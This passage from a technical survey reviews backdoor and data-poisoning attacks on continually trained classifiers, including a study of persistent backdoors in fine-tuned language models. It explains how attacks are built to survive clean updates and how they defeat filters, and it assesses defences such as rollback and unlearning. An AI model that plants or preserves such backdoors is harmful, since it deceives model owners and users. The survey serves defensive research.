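A backdoor can survive many rounds of clean updates if it depends mostly on weights that clean images barely use. To first order, a clean training step with learning rate η changes the loss on triggered images paired with the attacker's label by −η b·g, where b is the gradient of that loss and g is the gradient of the loss on the clean batch. The step weakens the backdoor if b·g is negative. Clean images hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them weakens the backdoor only by changing weights that it shares with ordinary classification.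 If it shares few of them, b·g is close to zero. Indiscriminate poisoning is easier to undo, because training on later, correctly labeled images of the same classes directly corrects the errors.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that methods that limit forgetting can also protect a backdoor, either by resisting changes to the weights it uses or by replaying triggered images. Some learners give each task its own parameters and freeze them afterwards, so later training can't overwrite a backdoor in them.

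Studies outside image classification support the points about replay and separate parameters. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), training a language model on new tasks reduced a backdoor's persistence to 67% and accuracy on the original task to 81%. Replaying data from the original task raised that accuracy to 88% but also restored the backdoor's persistence to 100%. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies classifiers for graph data, reports that a backdoor planted in the first task kept an ASR of 100% in a learner with separate parameters for each task.

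Distillation may protect a backdoor less. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a new network learned to match a backdoored network's outputs on clean images, and its ASR was almost zero when the trigger was an artificial pattern. The distillation term in LwF also uses clean new images, so it probably does little to preserve a backdoor, but LwF starts each round from the old weights, which already contain the backdoor.

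### Triggered images mixed into a test set

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) is an early study of backdoors in incremental learners. Umer, Dawson and Polikar trained a small network with EWC on permuted MNIST, where every task contains all ten digits but has its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. The network learned five tasks, one per update round. The attacker wanted it to fail on the first task but poisoned only later ones, adding a small grey square to 1% of the training images and labelling them "0".

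Umer and colleagues then tested the network on first-task images, with the square on 10%, 25% or 50% of them. When the attacker had poisoned rounds 2 to 5, accuracy was 92.0%, 83.3% and 68.6% respectively. These figures aren't attack success rates, because most or half of the test images carried no trigger. They do reveal how the network performed on the triggered images, since

accuracy on the mixture = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean images + q × accuracy on triggered images

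where q is the share with the trigger. Accuracy on clean images was 98.0%, so at q = 0.5 the network must have classified about 39% of the triggered images correctly and 61% wrongly. The other two mixtures give nearly the same answer. The table repeats the calculation for all three versions of the attack, and for Split MNIST.

| Rounds poisoned | Permuted MNIST: accuracy with half the images triggered | Implied error on triggered images | Split MNIST: accuracy with half the images triggered | Implied error on triggered images |
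|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 68.6% | 61% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.4% | 17% | 76.0% | 46% |
| 5 only | 91.4% | 15% | 75.1% | 46% |

The error rate on triggered images is not quite the ASR, because it counts any wrong label and may include triggered images of real 0s. If real 0s made up a tenth of these images, the ASR on the other digits after poisoning rounds 2 to 5 would be at most about 67%. Umer and colleagues don't report a baseline for how often an unpoisoned network misclassified images with the square.

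On Split MNIST, poisoning only the last round did slightly more damage than poisoning four rounds. The implied error on triggered images is 46% in both cases. The small difference comes from clean images of the first two digits, on which accuracy was 96.4% after the one-round attack and 98.6% after the four-round attack. They found the result surprising and suggested that using fewer false labels made the trigger more effective, but the equal error on triggered images doesn't support that explanation.

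These experiments show that poison added in a later round can affect a task the network learned earlier from clean data. Umer and colleagues also write that the network won't forget the false information over time, but they didn't test this. The attacker poisoned the last round in every version of the experiment, so no clean update followed.

### Eleven learners and three settings

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, tested whether a backdoor lasts through clean updates. They attacked 11 learners on permuted MNIST with ten tasks, poisoning either the first task, which was followed by nine clean updates, or the last. They added a checkerboard patch to 5% of the poisoned task's images and relabelled them as the task's first class. The experiments covered task-, class- and domain-incremental learning, though not every learner suited every setting.

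The measure was accuracy on triggered images, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Poisoning the first task of a learner with generative replay reduced this accuracy to nearly zero on all nine later tasks, although the training data for those tasks was clean. Poisoning the last task instead reduced accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks by only about 30%.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the network learns clean digits or the trigger first. If it learns clean digits first, it keeps using what it learned from them, and this competes with the trigger. But if the trigger comes first, the network relies on it immediately, and the protection against forgetting then preserves that reliance.

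Generative replay can also copy the trigger into other classes. On Split MNIST, Zhong and colleagues poisoned only the training round with 0s and 1s, but the generator later produced 2s and 3s with the checkerboard trigger on them. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that generators reproduce a fixed pattern well.

Zhong and colleagues tested six poison rates from 0.1% to 5% on permuted MNIST. At the lowest rate, about 60 images, poisoning the first task of an EWC learner reduced average accuracy on triggered images to 14.5% across all ten tasks, about 80% lower than without the attack. Poisoning tasks 2, 5 and 8 at 1% each did at least as much damage as poisoning a single task at 5%. This spread-out attack also worked when each poisoned task contained only a third of the checkerboard trigger and the full pattern appeared at test time.

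In the task-incremental setting, XdG resisted the spread of the backdoor better than the other learners. It assigns each task its own random subset of neurons, and these subsets overlap only slightly, so a trigger learned in one task has little effect on the others. Separate parameters can therefore confine a backdoor to one task, but also make it last there.

Permuted MNIST probably exaggerates how easily a backdoor spreads. If the attacker adds the patch after the pixels have been shuffled, as the description suggests, the patch is the only pattern that looks the same in every task. The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where classes arrived in stages. The learners performed poorly on those datasets even without poison, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that they forgot the backdoor along with everything else.

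### When backdoors fade

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, found that ordinary backdoors fade under repeated clean training. They trained a ResNet-9 on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10, then updated it 15 times on new images, with five epochs per update. The ten classes stayed the same, but from one update to the next they rotated the digits by another four degrees or shifted the colours of the photographs slightly. They used no special protection against forgetting.

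Li and colleagues tested three triggers: a visible patch (BadNets), a pattern blended into the whole image (Blend) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the initial training or in the first update. When the attacker poisoned the initial training, the attack success rate (ASR) started at 99% or more, then declined over the clean updates for all three triggers on both datasets. Ordinary accuracy stayed level over the same updates.

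To compare attacks, they counted how many updates after the poisoning the ASR stayed above 50%, up to a maximum of 14. They call this count the backdoor's survivability. Several conditions affected it:

- Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those from the first update.
- More visible triggers lasted longer, and WaNet, the least visible, faded fastest.
- Larger changes in the images from one update to the next made backdoors fade faster.
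- Poisoning two or five updates instead of one generally made a backdoor last longer, but not always.
- A higher poison rate helped at first, but beyond some point it shortened the backdoor's life, eventually to zero.

The last result doesn't match Li and colleagues' theory. They prove that if the loss is strongly convex, clean training eventually brings the weights arbitrarily close to the clean solution, and that this takes longer with more poison. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so clean training always returns to it. A deep network can have many sets of weights that fit the clean data equally well, some with a backdoor and some without, so the proof doesn't guarantee that clean training will remove the backdoor.

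Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero for every attack, but it also lowered accuracy after 15 updates from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. When the rate instead rose to 0.5 and came back down within each update, most backdoors disappeared after one update, and accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends partly on training settings that the owner may have chosen for other reasons.

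### Attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues also found that ordinary backdoors fade, and designed two attacks to prevent this. They studied task-incremental learning, mostly with five rounds of two classes each. Both attacks require more than poisoned images. In the blind attack, the attacker changes the owner's training code without seeing the data. In the latent attack, the attacker controls the whole training process, but only for one task.

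The blind attack is present in every task. The altered code adds triggers to a small share of each batch and changes the loss to

L(clean images) + λ L(triggered images with the attacker's label)

where λ sets the weight of the backdoor. It also limits how much the loss on earlier tasks may rise. Because the poisoning never stops, a high ASR from the blind attack doesn't show that a backdoor can survive clean updates.

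Guo and colleagues used their latent attack to test whether a backdoor survives later clean updates. They noticed that some neurons hardly change as a network learns new tasks, and that these are often the ones that matter most to the task just learned. During the poisoned task, the attacker estimates each neuron's importance in much the same way as EWC, selects most of the top 2%, and adds a small amount to their weights while training on triggered images. The owner then trains on every later task normally. Over 20 repeated runs, the loss on triggered images stayed low when the attacker used these stable neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when the attacker used randomly chosen ones.

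Guo and colleagues tested six learners with two network designs and three datasets. They planted the backdoor in the first task, usually by adding a 4-by-4-pixel black square to 5% of its images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Learner | Accuracy without attack | Latent attack: ASR | Latent attack: accuracy | Blind attack: ASR | Blind attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
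| SI | 81% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| EWC | 86% | 90% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| XdG | 86% | 82% | 78% | 89% | 81% |
| LwF | 88% | 90% | 83% | 95% | 84% |
| Generative replay | 64% | 89% | 63% | 94% | 59% |
| A-GEM | 91% | 93% | 88% | 92% | 88% |

A-GEM stores old images and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them. The latent attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 95% across all 36 combinations of learner, network and dataset.

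Other triggers worked nearly as well. A patch with random pixels in a random position lowered the latent attack's ASR by five percentage points for LwF and two for generative replay. An orange ball in real photographs produced an ASR of 86% for LwF and 82% for generative replay.

The latent attack also worked when it began in a later task. For EWC on Split MNIST, the ASR stayed between 89% and 99% and fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. (The paper's text gives this range as "0.89% to 0.99%", but its tables give ASR as fractions.) On the ten tasks of permuted MNIST, the ASR ranged from 81% to 97% for EWC and from 89% to 93% for A-GEM.

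Guo and colleagues may overstate how badly ordinary backdoors fail. They write that three earlier attacks stop working after two or three new tasks, and illustrate this with attention maps for a picture of a dog. But for LwF, the average ASR of those attacks over the five tasks was 73% to 75%, compared with 90% for the latent attack and 92% for the blind one. An attack that succeeded on every image for three tasks and then on none would average only 60%. The ordinary backdoors clearly weakened, but they must still have worked on many images in the later tasks.

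### Why clean test error hides a backdoor

The formula for Umer and colleagues' mixed test sets also shows why an owner may not notice a backdoor. An ordinary test set contains no triggered images, so q is zero and accuracy on triggered images doesn't affect the result. Even if one image in a thousand carried the trigger, a perfect backdoor would raise measured error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

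In Guo and colleagues' test of the latent attack on A-GEM and Split MNIST, the attack success rate stayed between 94% and 98%, falling by less than 0.8 points per task, so nearly every triggered image still received the attacker's label after the final update. Clean accuracy on Split MNIST fell by about 0.8 points per task, or about three points over four updates. To an owner who checked only clean accuracy, this would look like ordinary forgetting.

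Comparison with a matched clean run could have raised suspicion in this case. ResNet-18 with A-GEM averaged about 100% accuracy on Split MNIST without an attack and 93% under the latent attack. An owner who has no clean run can't measure this gap of about seven points.

Clean accuracy can recover while the backdoor remains. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tests a backdoor that the attacker writes directly into a network's weights. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 80.2% to 74.1%. One epoch of training on about 500 clean images raised it to 79.1%, but the ASR stayed above 99% through all 20 epochs of clean training.

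The same clean training had very different effects on other networks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 93.5% to 40.3% for a ResNet-18 but left it above 99% for a vision transformer. On SVHN, the ResNet-18's ASR fell to 3.1%, while the transformer's fell from 95.5% to 63.6%. The owner retrained only the final, fully connected layers, where the attacker had placed the backdoor, so updates to a whole network might give different results.

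An owner also can't tell from clean accuracy whether a backdoor has faded. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed level while the attack success rate fell.

### Learners built on pretrained networks

Many recent incremental learners start from a large vision transformer trained by someone else and keep its weights frozen. Some learn only prompts, which are small sets of numbers that the transformer processes along with each image. A backdoor that relies on the frozen weights may be harder to erase, because later updates can't change them.

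In *Attack On Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) attacked six learners of this kind using only poisoned images. The attacker supplies the images of one class and adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of them, but can't change their labels and knows neither the victim's weights nor the other suppliers' data. The attacker prepares the pattern by training a similar learner on other photographs, alternating between adjusting the pattern and updating the learner so that the pattern keeps working as the prompts change.

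The victim learned the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues divided these classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and poisoned a class in the first one. The table shows the average ASR at the end of training for four of the learners.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
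| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

The backdoor faded more when there were more updates, most clearly in CODA-Prompt. The other methods select a few prompts for each image, and for a triggered image they tend to select the one associated with the backdoor. CODA-Prompt combines all its prompts, so the clean ones still influence the result. In all these tests, clean accuracy differed from the unpoisoned learner's by about one point at most.

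Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the poisoning caused the high ASRs in the table, because a heavily optimised pattern can fool a network that was never trained on it. With a standard loss function, their pattern made unpoisoned learners choose the target class for 34% to 97% of images. When they changed the loss to prevent this, the rate fell to zero. The high ASRs are therefore due to the poisoned images, although the attacker also made the pattern three times stronger at test time. Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack that doesn't simulate later updates, started with a high ASR on L2P but lost much of it as new tasks arrived. It also faded in Guo and colleagues' tests, as did other attacks.

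Attacks that last in one kind of learner may do poorly in another. Lin and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' latent attack on five standard replay-based learners with a frozen transformer, poisoning 5% of the images in every task. After the last task, the attack success rate was 9% to 25% on CIFAR-10, 11% to 42% on CIFAR-100 and 20% to 68% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch had a higher success rate than the latent attack for four of the five learners.

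These low rates can't be due to clean updates, because the poisoning never stopped. Lin and colleagues trained for only one epoch per task and froze most of the network, which may have left the latent attack few weights to use. They also tested class-incremental learning, whereas Guo and colleagues' classifiers were given the task each image came from. Each result comes from a single run, and it is unclear how much of the lowest rates was due to the backdoor without an ASR for unpoisoned learners.

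## Can poison be detected or removed between updates?

Between updates, the owner of a classifier can inspect the incoming samples, measure how the last update changed the weights, or test the new version on trusted images. Each check can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

Filters for incoming samples usually look for outliers, which assumes that most of the data are clean. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this can fail in incremental training, where one malicious supplier may provide a whole round. If the supplier blurs every image but one, the sharp image is the outlier. Images of a new class also look unusual at first, because the classifier's owner has nothing to compare them with.

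A large change in the weights may mean poison, but new classes and clean batches that correct earlier damage also cause large changes. Small changes aren't necessarily safe either, since accumulative poisoning works through many of them.

Measuring accuracy on a trusted held-out set is the most direct check for poison, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor. Model owners also rarely have trusted images of new classes, and images set aside from the new batch may be poisoned too.

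### Filters that the attacker knows about

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked how well a filter protects a learner when the attacker knows exactly how the filter works. The learner is a two-class logistic regression that takes one gradient step per sample, so an update round is a single sample. It ignores any sample that the filter rejects. They analysed four filters:

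- The norm filter rejects a sample if x, its list of feature values, is too long as a vector.
- The labelling filter lets the attacker choose the input, but someone else labels it.
- The centroid filter rejects a sample that is too far from the average of its class.
- The Slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. Its score is |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages and μ_y is the average for the sample's label.

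The centroid and Slab filters take their averages from a clean starting set that the attacker can't alter.

A simple attack defeats the norm filter. The attacker chooses each sample x to point in the direction from the learner's current weights to the target weights. Each sample closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, much as in the linear drift model, so the weights approach the target quickly. Lowering the maximum length the filter allows makes each step shorter, but the attack still works.

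The attack works whenever a filter accepts very short vectors in the attacker's chosen direction, and the norm filter always does. The centroid filter accepts them if its threshold is larger than the distance from zero to one of the class averages. The Slab filter is also vulnerable if its threshold is too loose. If the threshold is tight, every sample it accepts pushes the weights in the correct direction along the line between the class averages, so an attacker who needs to push them the other way can't succeed with any number of poisoned samples. The labelling filter is weak if some correctly labelled input pushes the weights in the attacker's direction, and strong otherwise.

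### Two attackers

Wang and colleagues tested every filter except the labelling one on film reviews, breast-cancer records and two pairs of image classes (the digits 1 and 7, and FashionMNIST bags and sandals). The semi-online attacker is like the one in Wang and Chaudhuri's earlier study, but adds samples instead of altering them. The fully-online attacker is weaker than theirs. It sees the stream only up to the present, can add samples only at fixed positions, and tries to cause errors on clean samples throughout the stream.

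In the semi-online tests on images, the attacker added 100 samples after the clean stream and tried to reverse the classifier. The norm filter was the weakest defense. The Slab filter was potentially the strongest, because it could resist the attacks even when its threshold accepted 70% to 80% of clean samples.

In the fully-online tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream. The Slab filter was again the most effective on all four datasets, and the norm filter was the least effective. The centroid filter did better than the norm filter on the images and the cancer records, but not on the film reviews. Error was usually lowest when the threshold accepted 70% or 90% of clean samples. Stricter thresholds discarded too much useful data, and looser ones let in too much poison.

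The amount of harm also depended on how hard the classes were to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented problems, each protected by the norm filter and with one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones. In the first, each input is a single number and its sign is the label. Clean samples quickly undo the poison, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of them. In the second, inputs have 10,000 dimensions, and each clean sample is informative about only one, while a poisoned sample can shift 1,000 weights at once. The attacker almost certainly causes errors on at least half of the first million clean samples.

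Wang and colleagues leave neural networks and backdoors to future work. Their data-based filters would also be hard to use in class-incremental learning, because the owner would need trusted images of each new class before the round that introduces it.

### Save, test and roll back

Pawlak and colleagues propose judging each new round of data by its effect on the network. The owner saves the weights, trains on the round and tests whether the update looks poisoned. If it does, the owner restores the saved weights and discards the round.

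Their detector passes the round's images through the network before and after training on them. For each layer, it averages the network's activity over all the images and measures how far that average has moved. It then adds up these distances layer by layer. The running total rises more steeply in poisoned rounds than in clean ones. The detector expresses this steepness as an angle and raises an alarm if the angle exceeds a threshold.

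To set the threshold, the owner trains several times with different random seeds on one early round assumed to be clean, and records the angles. Pawlak and colleagues tested several ways to choose a threshold from these angles, using ten-class rounds from CIFAR-100 and their two blur attacks. BASE blurs the whole round, and BAIT blurs half of its classes.

| Threshold | Clean rounds accepted | BASE attacks caught | BAIT attacks caught | Overall accuracy, BASE / BAIT |
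|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 97.8% | 80% | 60% | 92.3% / 86.2% |
| 90th percentile | 97.8% | 85% | 70% | 93.8% / 89.2% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 91.1% | 95% | 70% | 92.3% / 84.6% |
| 75th percentile | 80.0% | 95% | 80% | 84.6% / 80.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the detector because most test rounds were clean. Pawlak and colleagues write that 92% were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time, about as often as theirs was for BASE and more often than it was for BAIT. However, their percentages fit a mix of 45 clean rounds and 20 poisoned ones, in which a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 69% of the time. With either mix, the separate rates for clean and poisoned rounds are more informative.

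How far an owner could trust an alarm depends on those rates and on how common attacks are. With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 2%. About three in four alarms would then be genuine if 8% of the rounds in a real stream contained a BASE attack, but only about one in four if 1% did. The 2% estimate comes from a single false alarm in 45 clean rounds, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

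Rolling back removes everything the network learned from the poisoned round, including its classes. On CIFAR-100 with LwF, the clean run averaged 48.8% accuracy over six rounds and reached 61.7% on the fourth, the round the attacker poisoned in the other runs. If the owner skipped that round and its classes counted as zero, the average would be about 38.5%, slightly worse than the 39.1% after an undetected BASE attack or the 39.9% after BAIT. The real figure might be a little higher, because skipping a round also makes the network forget less of the older classes. By this measure, rollback is worthwhile mainly if the owner can get clean images of the missing classes, and rolling back after a false alarm lowers accuracy about as much as an attack does.

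The detector might also mistake a genuine change in the data for poison. All its clean test rounds came from CIFAR-100, so the results don't show how it would react to other changes, such as images from a new camera. No one tried to design poison that would evade it, either.

### When a penalty on weight change can't help

Hu and Duan ask which attacks a regularisation-based learner can withstand in theory. They say a learner converges if its excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Excess risk measures how much worse the learner's weights are, over all rounds, than the best single set of weights.

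An attack that poisons K of T rounds is frequent if K grows in proportion to T and infrequent if K stays below a fixed limit. It is unbounded if the expected squared change to the data in a poisoned round grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack changes the data in a consistent direction, while the changes in an unshifted attack average to zero.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
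|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges if the learner checks its updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Converges, faster with a specially designed penalty |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks uses a one-weight version of the linear drift model, in which the strength of the penalty can change from round to round. If e_t is the weight's error after round t, then

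e_t = c_t e_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(noise + poison)

Here c_t is between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 1. If the attacker adds the same shift Δ in every round, the average error after T rounds is

Δ + (c₁c₂⋯c_T)(e₀ − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the learner ends up wrong by Δ. Otherwise, it keeps some of its initial error even without an attack. So if the penalty lets the learner learn from the data, it also lets it learn the shift. More generally, a consistent shift can be indistinguishable from a genuine change in the data.

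The proof for unbounded noise is simpler. Averaging T noisy rounds reduces the variance by at most a factor of T, so if the attacker's variance grows as fast as T, the error never disappears. Both proofs show that, for some problems, no penalty guarantees convergence. They don't show that every attack of this kind succeeds or cover replay.

### Comparing consecutive updates

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan add a check on the updates. The size of an update alone is misleading because a clean round that repairs old damage may move the weights further than a new attack does. Their check combines the last two updates so that the effects of all earlier rounds cancel out. With only one weight, and the same clean solution in both rounds, their formula reduces to

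d_t = |n_t − n_{t−1}|

where n_t is the total deviation, noise plus poison, in round t.

Suppose an old attack has left the weight 5 units too high, and each round moves the weight halfway to the value that fits the new data. A clean round without noise lowers the error to 2.5. A second clean round would lower it to 1.25, and the score would be zero even though both updates are fairly large. If the second round's data instead shift the fitted value up by 4, the error rises to 3.25. The score is then 4, although the update is only 0.75 units, much smaller than the clean one before it.

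The check can miss poison that shifts two consecutive rounds equally, because the shift cancels out in the formula. An attacker who increased the shift very slowly might therefore never trigger the check. A genuine change between two rounds raises the score just as poison does.

A high score doesn't show which of the two rounds was poisoned, so Hu and Duan's algorithm discards both. After an isolated attack, it therefore usually discards a clean round too. In describing their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Hu and Duan say they restored the version saved before the current round, which suggests they discarded only one round.

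They prove that with this check and an EWC-like penalty, K attacks over T rounds raise the final excess risk at most in proportion to K²/T. Chance variation is more likely to set off a false alarm over a longer stream, so the alarm threshold has to rise roughly as √T. An undetected attack can then shift its own round's solution in proportion to √T, but the penalty averages over all T rounds, which reduces the effect on the final weights to about 1/√T. K attacks in the same direction add up to K/√T, and squaring this gives K²/T.

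With K fixed at 10, K²/T falls from 1 at 100 rounds to 0.01 at 10,000. If the attacker instead poisons a fixed share of rounds, K²/T grows and the bound becomes useless. Lowering the allowed chance of any false alarm from 10% to 1% also makes the bound ten times as large, unless the noise is known to be well behaved.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures attacks by how early the poisoning starts and how long it lasts, instead of by the number of poisoned samples. It defines its guarantees in these terms because an attacker may be able to add more samples with little effort but cannot go back in time.

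### A penalty designed for constant noise

Discarding suspicious rounds doesn't work if the attacker poisons nearly all of them, because the learner would have almost nothing left to train on. If the poison is bounded and unshifted, Hu and Duan change the penalty instead. An attacker would put all the noise in the most sensitive direction, so the defender strengthens the penalty in the most sensitive directions until they are equally sensitive and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. The other directions keep the penalty that would be best without an attack.

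Hu and Duan call the resulting convergence fast, but their upper bounds on excess risk fall as 1/T for both this penalty and the EWC-like one, with a smaller constant for this penalty. Bose and colleagues similarly use their worst-case bounds to design more robust learners.

### What the proofs assume

Hu and Duan's convergence guarantees for both defences apply to a linear model. They assume that the labels are a linear function of the features plus independent noise, that the correct weights are the same in every round, and that the attacker changes only labels. For the consecutive-update check, the proof also assumes that the attacker can't see the next round's data when choosing the poison. For each direction of the weights, a fixed share of the rounds must provide some information.

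The exact formula for the special penalty also requires the features to vary along the same principal directions in every round. The comparison with EWC covers a special case in which the same directions always need extra protection.

### Experiments on CIFAR

Hu and Duan tested the consecutive-update check over 100 rounds, ten of them poisoned. The check raised an alarm if the score was at least 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, and it caught all ten attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check was similar to accuracy without an attack, even though the check discarded data.

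These attacks may have been easy to catch. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features that a frozen network extracted from an image. A simple filter on feature values would probably have caught this too. The proofs assume a different attack, in which labels are changed. Each round was a random sample of the same data, so the experiments don't show how often the check would mistake a genuine change in the data for an attack.

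When only ten rounds were poisoned, a learner modelled on iCaRL did better than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to its clean stored images counteracting the poisoned ones. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, the attacker could add optimised, unshifted noise to every round. There the iCaRL-style learner did much worse than EWC, and the special penalty reduced the loss of accuracy.

Hu and Duan attribute the reversal to the iCaRL-style learner having no penalty on weight change, which leaves it more sensitive to noise in the worst direction. Its stored images may also have contained noise, since no round was guaranteed to be clean. Replay therefore seems to help most when attacks are rare enough that most stored images are clean.

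### Tracing poison after an attack

If an attack goes undetected and the owner later notices a suspicious prediction, influence functions may help trace the cause. They estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, so the owner could in principle remove the most influential examples.

Influence scores are poor at detecting poison in deep networks. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, and only two were among the 190 images with the highest scores. The paper also tried the exact calculation, which removes one image at a time and retrains the network. Many poisoned images still had almost as little effect as ordinary ones, probably because the remaining poison was enough to keep the attack working.

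*Delta-Influence* (2024) also found that standard influence functions fail to identify poison in deep networks, and proposed a modified method that starts from an affected test image. To apply it to an incrementally trained classifier, the owner would also need to have kept the old training images and to account for every later update in the calculation.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with either flipped labels or a backdoor. The methods were unreliable even though the owner was assumed to know exactly which images were poisoned, and some worked against one attack but not another. Against flipped labels, two methods preserved the network's usefulness but removed almost none of what it had learned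 from the poison.

Model owners will often find only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the undiscovered poison reintroduces the backdoor. They developed an unlearning method for this situation. It reduced average accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD, the earlier method it builds on.

Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that ordinary unlearning methods damage the tasks the owner wants to keep, and that later training can bring back what the network had unlearned. Most of these methods also need old data, which many incremental learners discard. Adhikari and colleagues instead train a second network to generate separate weights for each task, so the owner can remove a whole task without its data. In principle, this could remove a round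 the owner knows is poisoned, but it would be less useful when only a few of the round's images are bad.

An attacker can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning much slower, then ask the model's owner to delete it. This attack wastes computing time even if it doesn't affect accuracy.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Clean data lost or altered | Extra storage | Extra computation |
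|---|---|---|---|
| Slab filter (Wang and colleagues) | Usually 10–30% of clean samples at the best thresholds | Two class averages | Very little |
| Rollback (Pawlak and colleagues) | 2–20% of clean rounds, depending on the threshold | An older copy of the weights | Repeated training on one clean round |
| Consecutive-update check (Hu and Duan) | Usually one clean round per isolated attack, if it discards both | About five numbers per weight, with an approximation | Curvature estimates in each round |
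| Retraining from scratch | None, if the owner finds all the poison | All past images | A full training run |

The exact version of Hu and Duan's check stores 3p² + 2p numbers for a network with p weights. For the 76,800 weights they trained on CIFAR-100, that is about 71 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An approximation that ignores interactions between weights reduces this to about 1.5 megabytes. Gradient clipping needs no extra storage.

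The harm from rejecting genuine changes in the data is harder to estimate, because most of these experiments used clean data that changed little from round to round. If a detector discards the first pictures of snow sent to a traffic-sign classifier, the classifier will keep making mistakes in winter. A detector that judges new images against those from the previous season may reject the next batch of snow pictures too.

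Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that a detector can distinguish poisoned images from unfamiliar ones. They compared the outputs of the current network with those of older saved versions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, poisoned CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, which the network had not trained on. With older versions, the difference in outputs grew more for the poisoned images than for the house numbers. The comparison may not help against poison such as blur, which the attacker doesn't optimise against the current weights.
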